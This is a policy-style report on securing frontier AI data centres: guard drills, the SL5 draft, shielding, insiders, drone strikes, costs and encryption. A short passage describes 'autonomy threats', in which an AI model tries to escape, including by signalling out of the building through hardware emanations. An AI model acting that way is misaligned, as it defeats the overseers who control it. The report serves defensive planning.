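A drill can replace a claimed response time with a measured one. A tester triggers a sensor without warning the guards, and observers note when the alarm appears, when the operator decides it is real, when the guards leave and when they reach the target. Separate times are more useful than a total because they show where the delay occurs, and a delay in the control room needs a different remedy from one in traffic.

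eCFR already requires similar records for real alarms at contractors' sites. The monitoring station must note when it received the alarm, when it dispatched the guards and when they arrived, and keep the record for 12 months. At a site where guards go to every alarm, each false one is therefore a free drill. An interior alarm system that stays within the SCIF limit of one false alarm every 30 days would provide at most about 12 a year for each partition.

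A few drills say little about how reliably guards meet the time limit. Suppose a site passes if its guards arrive on time in at least eight of ten drills. Guards who meet the limit only half the time would still pass about once in 18 attempts. Guards who meet it 80% of the time would fail about once in three. To show with 95% confidence that its guards meet the limit at least 80% of the time, a site needs 14 successful drills in a row.

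Drills with armed responders can be dangerous if someone mistakes a tester for an attacker. A supervisor should know about the drill and be able to stop it, and the testers should avoid confronting the guards. Police can't reasonably be expected to respond to a staged emergency every month, so the operator has to rely on police records of real calls and on occasional joint exercises. Testing whether the responders would defeat attackers requires a mock attack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages one at each US nuclear power plant at least once every three years.

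The timing of the drills matters as much as their number. Guards who are late in only 20% of drills meet the contractors' target, but if all the late arrivals happen during the evening rush hour, an intruder who has watched the road will attack then, and the guards will almost always be late. A useful programme therefore repeats the drills under the worst conditions an intruder could choose, such as heavy traffic, a shift change or a storm, and judges the site by its slowest results.

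## Stricter standards proposed for frontier AI, and the attacks they address

Proposals for protecting frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time, first specify the type of attacker and then set out what the building needs to stop them. BIS, by contrast, set its 15-minute limit without specifying what sort of attacker the guards would face.

### Five levels of attacker

Most of these proposals use a scale that RAND, an American research institute, introduced in 2024. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels, each by the most capable attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

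| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security firm Irregular, summarises a report that the firm's chief executive co-wrote. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and estimates which attackers could manage each one. Many are digital, but Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also lists planting a portable device, an armed break-in and a military takeover. Attackers can also bribe or extort staff, or get their own agent hired.

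The levels assume very different attackers. An SL5 attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, and is much stronger than the saboteur with hand tools in the earlier examples. Such an attacker could rent a building opposite the gate, buy the same fence sensor to practise on, and offer a technician a lifetime's pay as a bribe.

RAND's scale measures protection against the theft of weights, so a site could rate highly on it and still be easy to wreck.

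### What the SL5 draft takes from the SCIF rules

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the top level, SL5, into specific requirements. It is a preliminary draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The requirements are meant for a company close to automating its own AI research, whose models a rival state would badly want to steal or stop.

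The draft places every system with network access to protected models or secrets inside a "Red Zone", which the company builds to an applicable subset of the SCIF rules. A Red Zone can be a server hall or an office in San Francisco where researchers work. Systems that handle the weights directly sit in a further enclosure called a Weight Enclave.

| Subject | 2025 export rule | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
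| Walls, floor and ceiling | One SCIF paragraph, on wall variations | A continuous barrier on all sides |
| Windows | None in server core areas | None, unless a safety code requires them |
| Sound | No specific requirement | Sound Group 3 or 4, the SCIF acoustic grades |
| Radio signals | No specific requirement | Shielded rooms and, for Weight Enclaves, shielded racks |
| Entrances | Guards at selected access points | Two interlocking doors at every entrance and exit |
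| Site boundary | Roving patrol or PIDS | A fence as one possible outer layer |
| Alarm response | 15 minutes | 5 minutes for open storage, 15 for closed |
| Approval of the room | Nobody named | The company's own security chief or site security manager |

The draft does not specify which kind of storage a server hall is. If it counts as open storage, which is the closer match, the guards have five minutes to respond.

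That is much better than 15, but not always enough. The draft requires sensors at the entrances to the Red Zone and motion detection inside it, but no sensors at the fence. As in the earlier example, guards five minutes away would reach a saboteur too late if the first alarm came from the inner door. An operator worried about sabotage would need to add a PIDS or an alarm further out.

Naming someone to approve the room fills a gap that BIS left, but it lets the company certify its own security. A security chief who refuses to approve a hall may delay the use of billions of dollars of hardware. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of this self-certification as an open question. Approval from an outside inspector with the power to refuse would be more convincing.

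### How the threat changes the selection

The choice of SCIF rules for a site depends on whether the company wants to stop only the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also sabotage, the theft of research ideas, and "autonomy threats", in which an AI model tries to escape or do damage. The task force has not set one list of rules for every site.

The draft does not match individual rules to these threats, but some pairings are fairly clear. Soundproofing helps protect research ideas, which people discuss aloud, but does nothing for model weights. The threat of sabotage makes it much more important to separate power, cooling and fire suppression, because a fault in a shared system could stop several halls at once. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how far to separate these systems between Red Zones.

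Autonomy threats strengthen the case for radio shielding. A model that controlled its own workload might send a message out of the building by varying the signals its hardware gives off. This is speculative, but a shield that stops an outsider from listening would also block the message.

### Why construction can't wait

The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is too little time to rebuild a running server hall. Shielding has to go into the walls, floor and ceiling before the racks arrive, with no gaps around pipes, cables or doors.

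Chip designers have an even earlier deadline, because they have to include security features before they send the design to the factory. Buyers who wait until the chip is on sale can only choose among the features it already has.

Clearing staff also takes time, so a company could finish a hall on schedule but have too few cleared people to run it. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter a Red Zone without an escort. These clearances require long disclosure forms, interviews with candidates and their referees, and a new check every 13 months.

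If a campus takes about two years to design and build (a rough guess), a hall due to open in late 2028 needs its security requirements now. Operators therefore have to decide while the task force can still change its draft. They could sensibly build the parts that are hardest to change, such as continuous walls, space for shielding and separate utility routes, and choose locks and sensors later.

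### Signals that escape through the walls

Electronic equipment gives off weak radio signals, and its power draw varies slightly as it works. Both can carry traces of the data it is processing. TEMPEST is the US government's name for its work on these leaks, which are also called emanations. A spy who picks them up from a van parked outside the fence does not set off the perimeter alarms.

Thiergart and colleagues require each Red Zone to have radio shielding around it and equipment that smooths its power supply, and they ban wireless devices. In Weight Enclaves, racks that process protected models also need shielded enclosures that reduce signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

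Shielding is more useful for protecting encryption keys than for protecting the weights themselves. If a spy could recover data from outside the building at an assumed rate of 1,000 bits a second, a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to collect, but a 256-bit key would take a quarter of a second. A spy who already had a copy of the encrypted weights could then read them.

Cooling makes good shielding difficult. The SCIF rules require bars about six inches apart across large ducts, which keep a person out, but a 10-gigahertz signal has a wavelength of just over an inch and passes easily between them. Designers usually fit a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes instead, which lets air through but blocks radio waves. The honeycomb also resists airflow, so a hall with 19 square metres of supply ducts would need larger openings or stronger fans.

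The task force has not settled whether every rack needs the full 100 decibels of shielding. Nobody has publicly reported a theft of frontier model weights through emanations, and an attacker would probably try a bribe or a network intrusion first. Shielding makes sense for a company that expects an SL5 attacker, but at a site with an unguarded loading door, securing the door is more urgent.

### What NIST and other proposals cover

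*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from NIST, covers the computing environment (access, management, computation and storage). Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that full protection also depends on the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and staff, but they assign all of these to a related effort. The draft has no section on emanations.

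NIST published SP 800-239 in July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. It includes advice on firmware, monitoring and shared hardware, but none on wall strength or guards. NIST has put facility construction and physical and personnel security on a workshop agenda, so it may eventually publish guidance on them.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of a site that trains frontier models. Its main finding is that these standards were not designed for AI training. The think tank argues that attacks on buildings and on power and cooling controls matter more when the attacker is a capable state. It also finds that data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient emanations controls outside classified environments.

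The think tank recommends starting from an existing set of controls, such as NIST 800-53, and adding requirements for AI, as the SL5 Task Force did. The near-term recommendations in the think tank's summary cover stored copies of models, management networks and plans for handling incidents, but not walls, guards or shielding.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes that NIST write an AI data centre standard with the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and industry. The defence and intelligence agencies would particularly help with the building's physical security, because they have far more experience than NIST of protecting sites against foreign spies.

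### What AI companies publish

AI companies publish much less about their physical security than about their models. *Securing AI Data Centers*, a brief from the security vendor Eclypsium, reproduces six measures that OpenAI proposed for protecting advanced AI, including "innovation in operational and physical security for datacenters".

In its original post, from May 2024, OpenAI listed conventional methods such as fortification, round-the-clock monitoring, two-person rules and bans on carrying storage devices in or out. It also suggested remote switches that could isolate a data centre or wipe its data after suspected tampering. The measures are sensible, but OpenAI did not specify a wall rating, a number of guards or a response time, so an outsider cannot check whether a site meets them.

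Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft. The task force warns that being listed as a contributor does not imply endorsement, so their involvement is not a commitment to build to the standard.

Companies have good reason to keep some details private, such as patrol schedules, which would help an attacker. But they could safely publish the standard they build to, the name of their assessor and the share of drills in which guards arrived on time.

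### Insiders with valid badges

Walls and fence sensors don't stop people who work in the server hall. Guo and Tomlinson warn that employees, contractors and administrators could abuse their access to steal or sabotage models. They also count AI agents as insiders, because the agents act on their own inside the system.

Hardware at large AI sites fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and some of those failures will require a technician to open a rack. Each repair gives the technician a legitimate reason to be near equipment that holds the model weights.

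A badge scan may not prove that the badge's owner is in the building, as a criminal case at Google shows. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and computing systems. According to the indictment, he copied material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted it to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026.

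Ding took documents rather than weights, and he didn't need to enter a server hall. A fingerprint check at the entrance would have exposed the borrowed badge, but it would not have stopped the uploads.

Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people to be present in Red Zones at all times. Visitors and vendors need a continuous escort, and the company logs what they do. The two-person rule is a strong defence against one dishonest technician, provided that the second person understands the work well enough to notice something wrong.

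It is weaker against a patient state that gets two agents hired. Suppose they join a pool of 200 technicians, both work 250 shifts a year, and a computer pairs the staff at random for each shift. The two agents have a 1 in 199 chance of working together on a given shift, but about a 72% chance of doing so at least once in a year. If the company paired people at random once and never changed the pairs, the chance would be 0.5%.

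In a permanent pair, one partner has years to win over or blackmail the other, so NIST suggests rotating the people who share authority. A reasonable compromise is to rotate the pairs but assign jobs at the last minute, so that two hostile agents who happen to be paired cannot choose the rack or prepare their tools.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough for SL5. A company can check public records and interview referees, but it cannot search intelligence files for links to a foreign spy agency. They suggest that companies may need government help, through classified contracts, information sharing or new laws.

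### Builders on a working campus

Construction gives outsiders access that no visitor would get later. A builder can hide devices, weaken walls, copy keys and photograph the cable routes. What the builder leaves behind may not be used for years.

In 1985 the United States stopped work on a new embassy building in Moscow after finding listening devices that Soviet workers had built into the structure. It eventually removed the top two floors and had American workers build four secure ones in their place. The SL5 draft's summary of construction requirements, like BIS's rule, leaves out the SCIF rules on who may build a secure room.

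An AI campus can remain a construction site for years. A gigawatt site with 100 racks in each hall would have about 70 halls. If the operator opened one a month, builders would be on the campus for nearly six years and would spend most of that time working beside halls already running.

The simplest protection is to treat the unfinished part as a separate site with its own fence, gate and badges, and to move the boundary as halls open. Before the operator brings model weights into a new hall, a team that did not build it should inspect the walls and ducts, compare them with photographs taken during construction, and change every lock and alarm code. The inspection won't find every hidden device, so vetting the builders is also important. It matters most for the walls of a Weight Enclave, where the work is limited enough for a small crew.

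### Power and cooling

The Metcalf attack showed that a saboteur can damage power equipment without crossing the fence. Part of a data centre's power supply also lies on land the operator doesn't own.

In September 2025, arsonists set fire to two electricity pylons in south-east Berlin. About 50,000 customers lost power, some of them for more than two days. A letter claiming responsibility named companies at the nearby Adlershof technology park as the target. Better sensors on those companies' own fences could not have prevented the fire.

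Backup generators help against this kind of attack, but not if the emergency forces the operator to stop them. After the strike on an Amazon Web Services (AWS) site in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, the fire department shut off both the facility's power and its generators, according to AWS's status page. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes the update, which said AWS was still waiting for permission to restore power.

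A loss of cooling leaves even less time. If the chillers for the earlier 14-megawatt hall stop but the pumps keep running, a tank with 100 cubic metres of cold water can absorb the heat for about five minutes before it warms by 10°C. Absorbing an hour of heat would take 1,200 cubic metres. Without stored cold water, the operator has to shut the racks down almost at once.

Guards 15 minutes away can't prevent that shutdown. Spare chillers on the opposite side of the building, walls that block the view of transformers, and spare parts on site are more useful. Large transformers can take a year or more to replace, so keeping a spare can help more than speeding up patrols. Neither the SL5 draft nor the NIST draft sets requirements for this outdoor equipment.

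Police sometimes stop such attacks before a fence sensor could detect anything. Seth Pendley, a Texan, planned to blow up an AWS data centre in Virginia in the hope of disabling much of the internet. An informant alerted the FBI, which arrested him months later, in April 2021, after he collected what he thought were explosives from an undercover employee. A judge later sentenced him to ten years in prison.

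### Drones and missiles

At the start of March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian strikes damaged three AWS data centres. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports the company's statement that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the structures and disrupted power, and water from the fire suppression caused further damage.

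*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that banks and payment services lost access to their systems. AWS expected a long recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). In September, AWS concluded that it was "unable to restore access to the resources ..." that some customers held only at two of the sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had already resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data that remained accessible.

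Seven months later, Ukraine attacked data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. A strike on 8 October shut down its site at Sasovo, and traffic on the company's network fell to about 70% of normal (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*). The next day Yandex confirmed a strike at Kaluga. *Several modules of Yandex's data center in Russia completely knocked out* (Meduza, 2026) reports that the company described several modules there as "completely disabled" and could not say when the equipment would work again.

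The Council on Foreign Relations says that three Yandex sites were hit that week and that they held the company's supercomputers, which use Nvidia A100 chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Ukraine then hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. An attacker who wants to slow a rival's AI programme may therefore strike a site during construction.

A site's ordinary defences offer almost no protection against drones. A drone flying at 180 km/h crosses 600 feet of open ground in under four seconds, and a sensor cable on a fence doesn't detect anything flying over it. To give five minutes' warning, a radar would have to detect the drone 15 kilometres away. In that time staff could take shelter and perhaps save the state of a training run, but they could not protect the building. Private companies in the United States generally may not jam or shoot down drones,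 so stopping an attack is mostly a job for governments.

The UAE is rethinking how and where to build its largest AI project, a planned 5-gigawatt campus, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report based on six people familiar with the matter. The country will probably build a network of smaller, hardened sites instead of a single ten-square-mile site near Abu Dhabi, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026).

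A Chinese account of the same plans, 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), lists the other measures under consideration:

- underground halls, with the most sensitive data inside mountains;
- missile and drone interceptors, and electronic jamming;
- blast-resistant concrete;
- extra backup power and cooling.

G42, the Emirati company building the campus, replied that construction was on schedule and that it continually reviewed the details for security and resilience.

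Dispersal limits what one strike can destroy, but it raises the total cost of protecting site perimeters. A square campus of ten square miles has a perimeter of about 20 kilometres. Five square sites with the same total area have a combined perimeter of about 46 kilometres. At the nuisance alarm rate assumed earlier, this raises the number of daily alarms from about 200 to about 460. Each site also needs its own gates and responders.

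Dispersal also conflicts with the SL5 draft's protection against theft. Each Weight Enclave must fit within a single facility, and larger transfers between enclaves must be carried on encrypted drives. The rate in BIS's export rule would have let a terabyte out in six months, which is too slow for two sites to train a large model together by exchanging updates over a network. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across several sites may be infeasible under this constraint and are looking for ways around it.

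Backups create a similar conflict on a smaller scale. If a company keeps a copy of the weights at a second site, a missile strike on the first could destroy the accelerators but not the years of research that produced the model. The copy also gives thieves a second place to steal the model from, but for most companies it is worth the risk because they can encrypt it and keep it offline.

### The objection from cost and speed

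SCIF-style construction would add about 3% to the price of an AI site if it raised the cost of everything except the computing hardware by 10%, which is only an assumption. On Epoch AI's figures, those parts of the site cost about $14 billion per gigawatt, so the increase would be $1.4 billion per gigawatt. Critics can argue that such construction would make AI sites too expensive and too slow to build.

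Delay could easily cost more than the extra construction. If the $30 billion of hardware has a useful life of five years, each idle month wastes $500 million. A three-month wait for an inspector or a shielded door would cost as much as the construction. A company racing its competitors might value those months even more.

This is a strong argument against adding SCIF features late, but a weaker one against planning them from the start, when builders can put up the stronger walls while the operator waits for power connections and chips. The task force makes the same distinction by publishing the requirements that take longest to meet first.

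Read literally, the two-person rule requires a pair in every Red Zone at all hours. Staffing each pair around the clock takes about ten employees, so a gigawatt site with 70 halls would need 700. At $90,000 each, the figure used earlier for guards, they would cost $63 million a year, less than 1% of the site's annual cost. Skilled technicians would cost more. Finding and vetting 700 people at the highest clearance is probably harder than paying them. The operator could reduce the number by treating several halls as one zone, or by locking empty halls and requiring a pair only when someone goes in.

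Not every site needs the stricter standards. A hall that runs an openly published model for customers has no secret weights to protect, although its chips are still expensive. The cost is much easier to justify for the few sites that hold a company's most advanced unreleased models.

### Rules written for paper and conversation

Another objection is that SCIF rules protect documents and spoken secrets, which server halls don't contain. This is largely right about soundproofing, as the earlier comparison of walls showed, but the SL5 draft requires acoustic protection for Red Zones in general, with no exception for noisy server halls.

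The objection is much weaker for offices. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and know-how for improving AI systems. Some of these can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and a rival who learns a better training method may not need to steal the weights. The SCIF rules on sound and sight lines therefore suit the rooms where researchers work well, while the rules on full-height walls, alarms and inspection help in both places.

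Thiergart and colleagues concede that SL5 may need an updated version of the SCIF rules, with additions for AI data centres. The new version could drop the soundproofing requirement for server halls and add requirements for features the current rules barely cover, such as very large cooling openings, outdoor chillers and trucks delivering racks.

### Encryption and tamper-resistant chips

A more fundamental objection is that companies should spend the money on securing the chips instead. If the weights stay encrypted everywhere except inside a tamper-resistant accelerator, a thief who copies the drives gets nothing useful. Confidential computing works roughly this way. Guo and Tomlinson explain that it processes data in an isolated part of the hardware that even the operator's administrators cannot read. Unlike guards, it also protects against someone who breaks in over the network.

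Current chips don't fully provide this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation depends partly on a separate general-purpose processor. Attackers might also combine several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone. Most importantly for a server hall, the manufacturers' security claims exclude physical attacks.

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on confidential computing in server processors. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a processor and its memory to recover secret keys, which they could also use to undermine the protection of Nvidia accelerators. Someone has to open the server to install the device, so a second technician at the rack or an alarm on the tray could stop the attack.

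Encryption can therefore give guards more time to respond. Distant guards barely have time to reach an intruder who can copy a terabyte of unencrypted data in 17 minutes. If encryption forces the intruder to open a tray and attack the hardware instead, the job may take much longer, and the same guards are more likely to arrive before it is done.

Encryption doesn't help against sabotage. An attacker can still smash an encrypted accelerator with a hammer, or stop a whole hall by hitting its chillers with a drone. A company worried only about stolen weights could reasonably spend more on encryption hardware and key management than on guards. A company that also needs the site to keep running has to protect the building, its power and its cooling, and have enough capacity elsewhere to keep operating if they fail.
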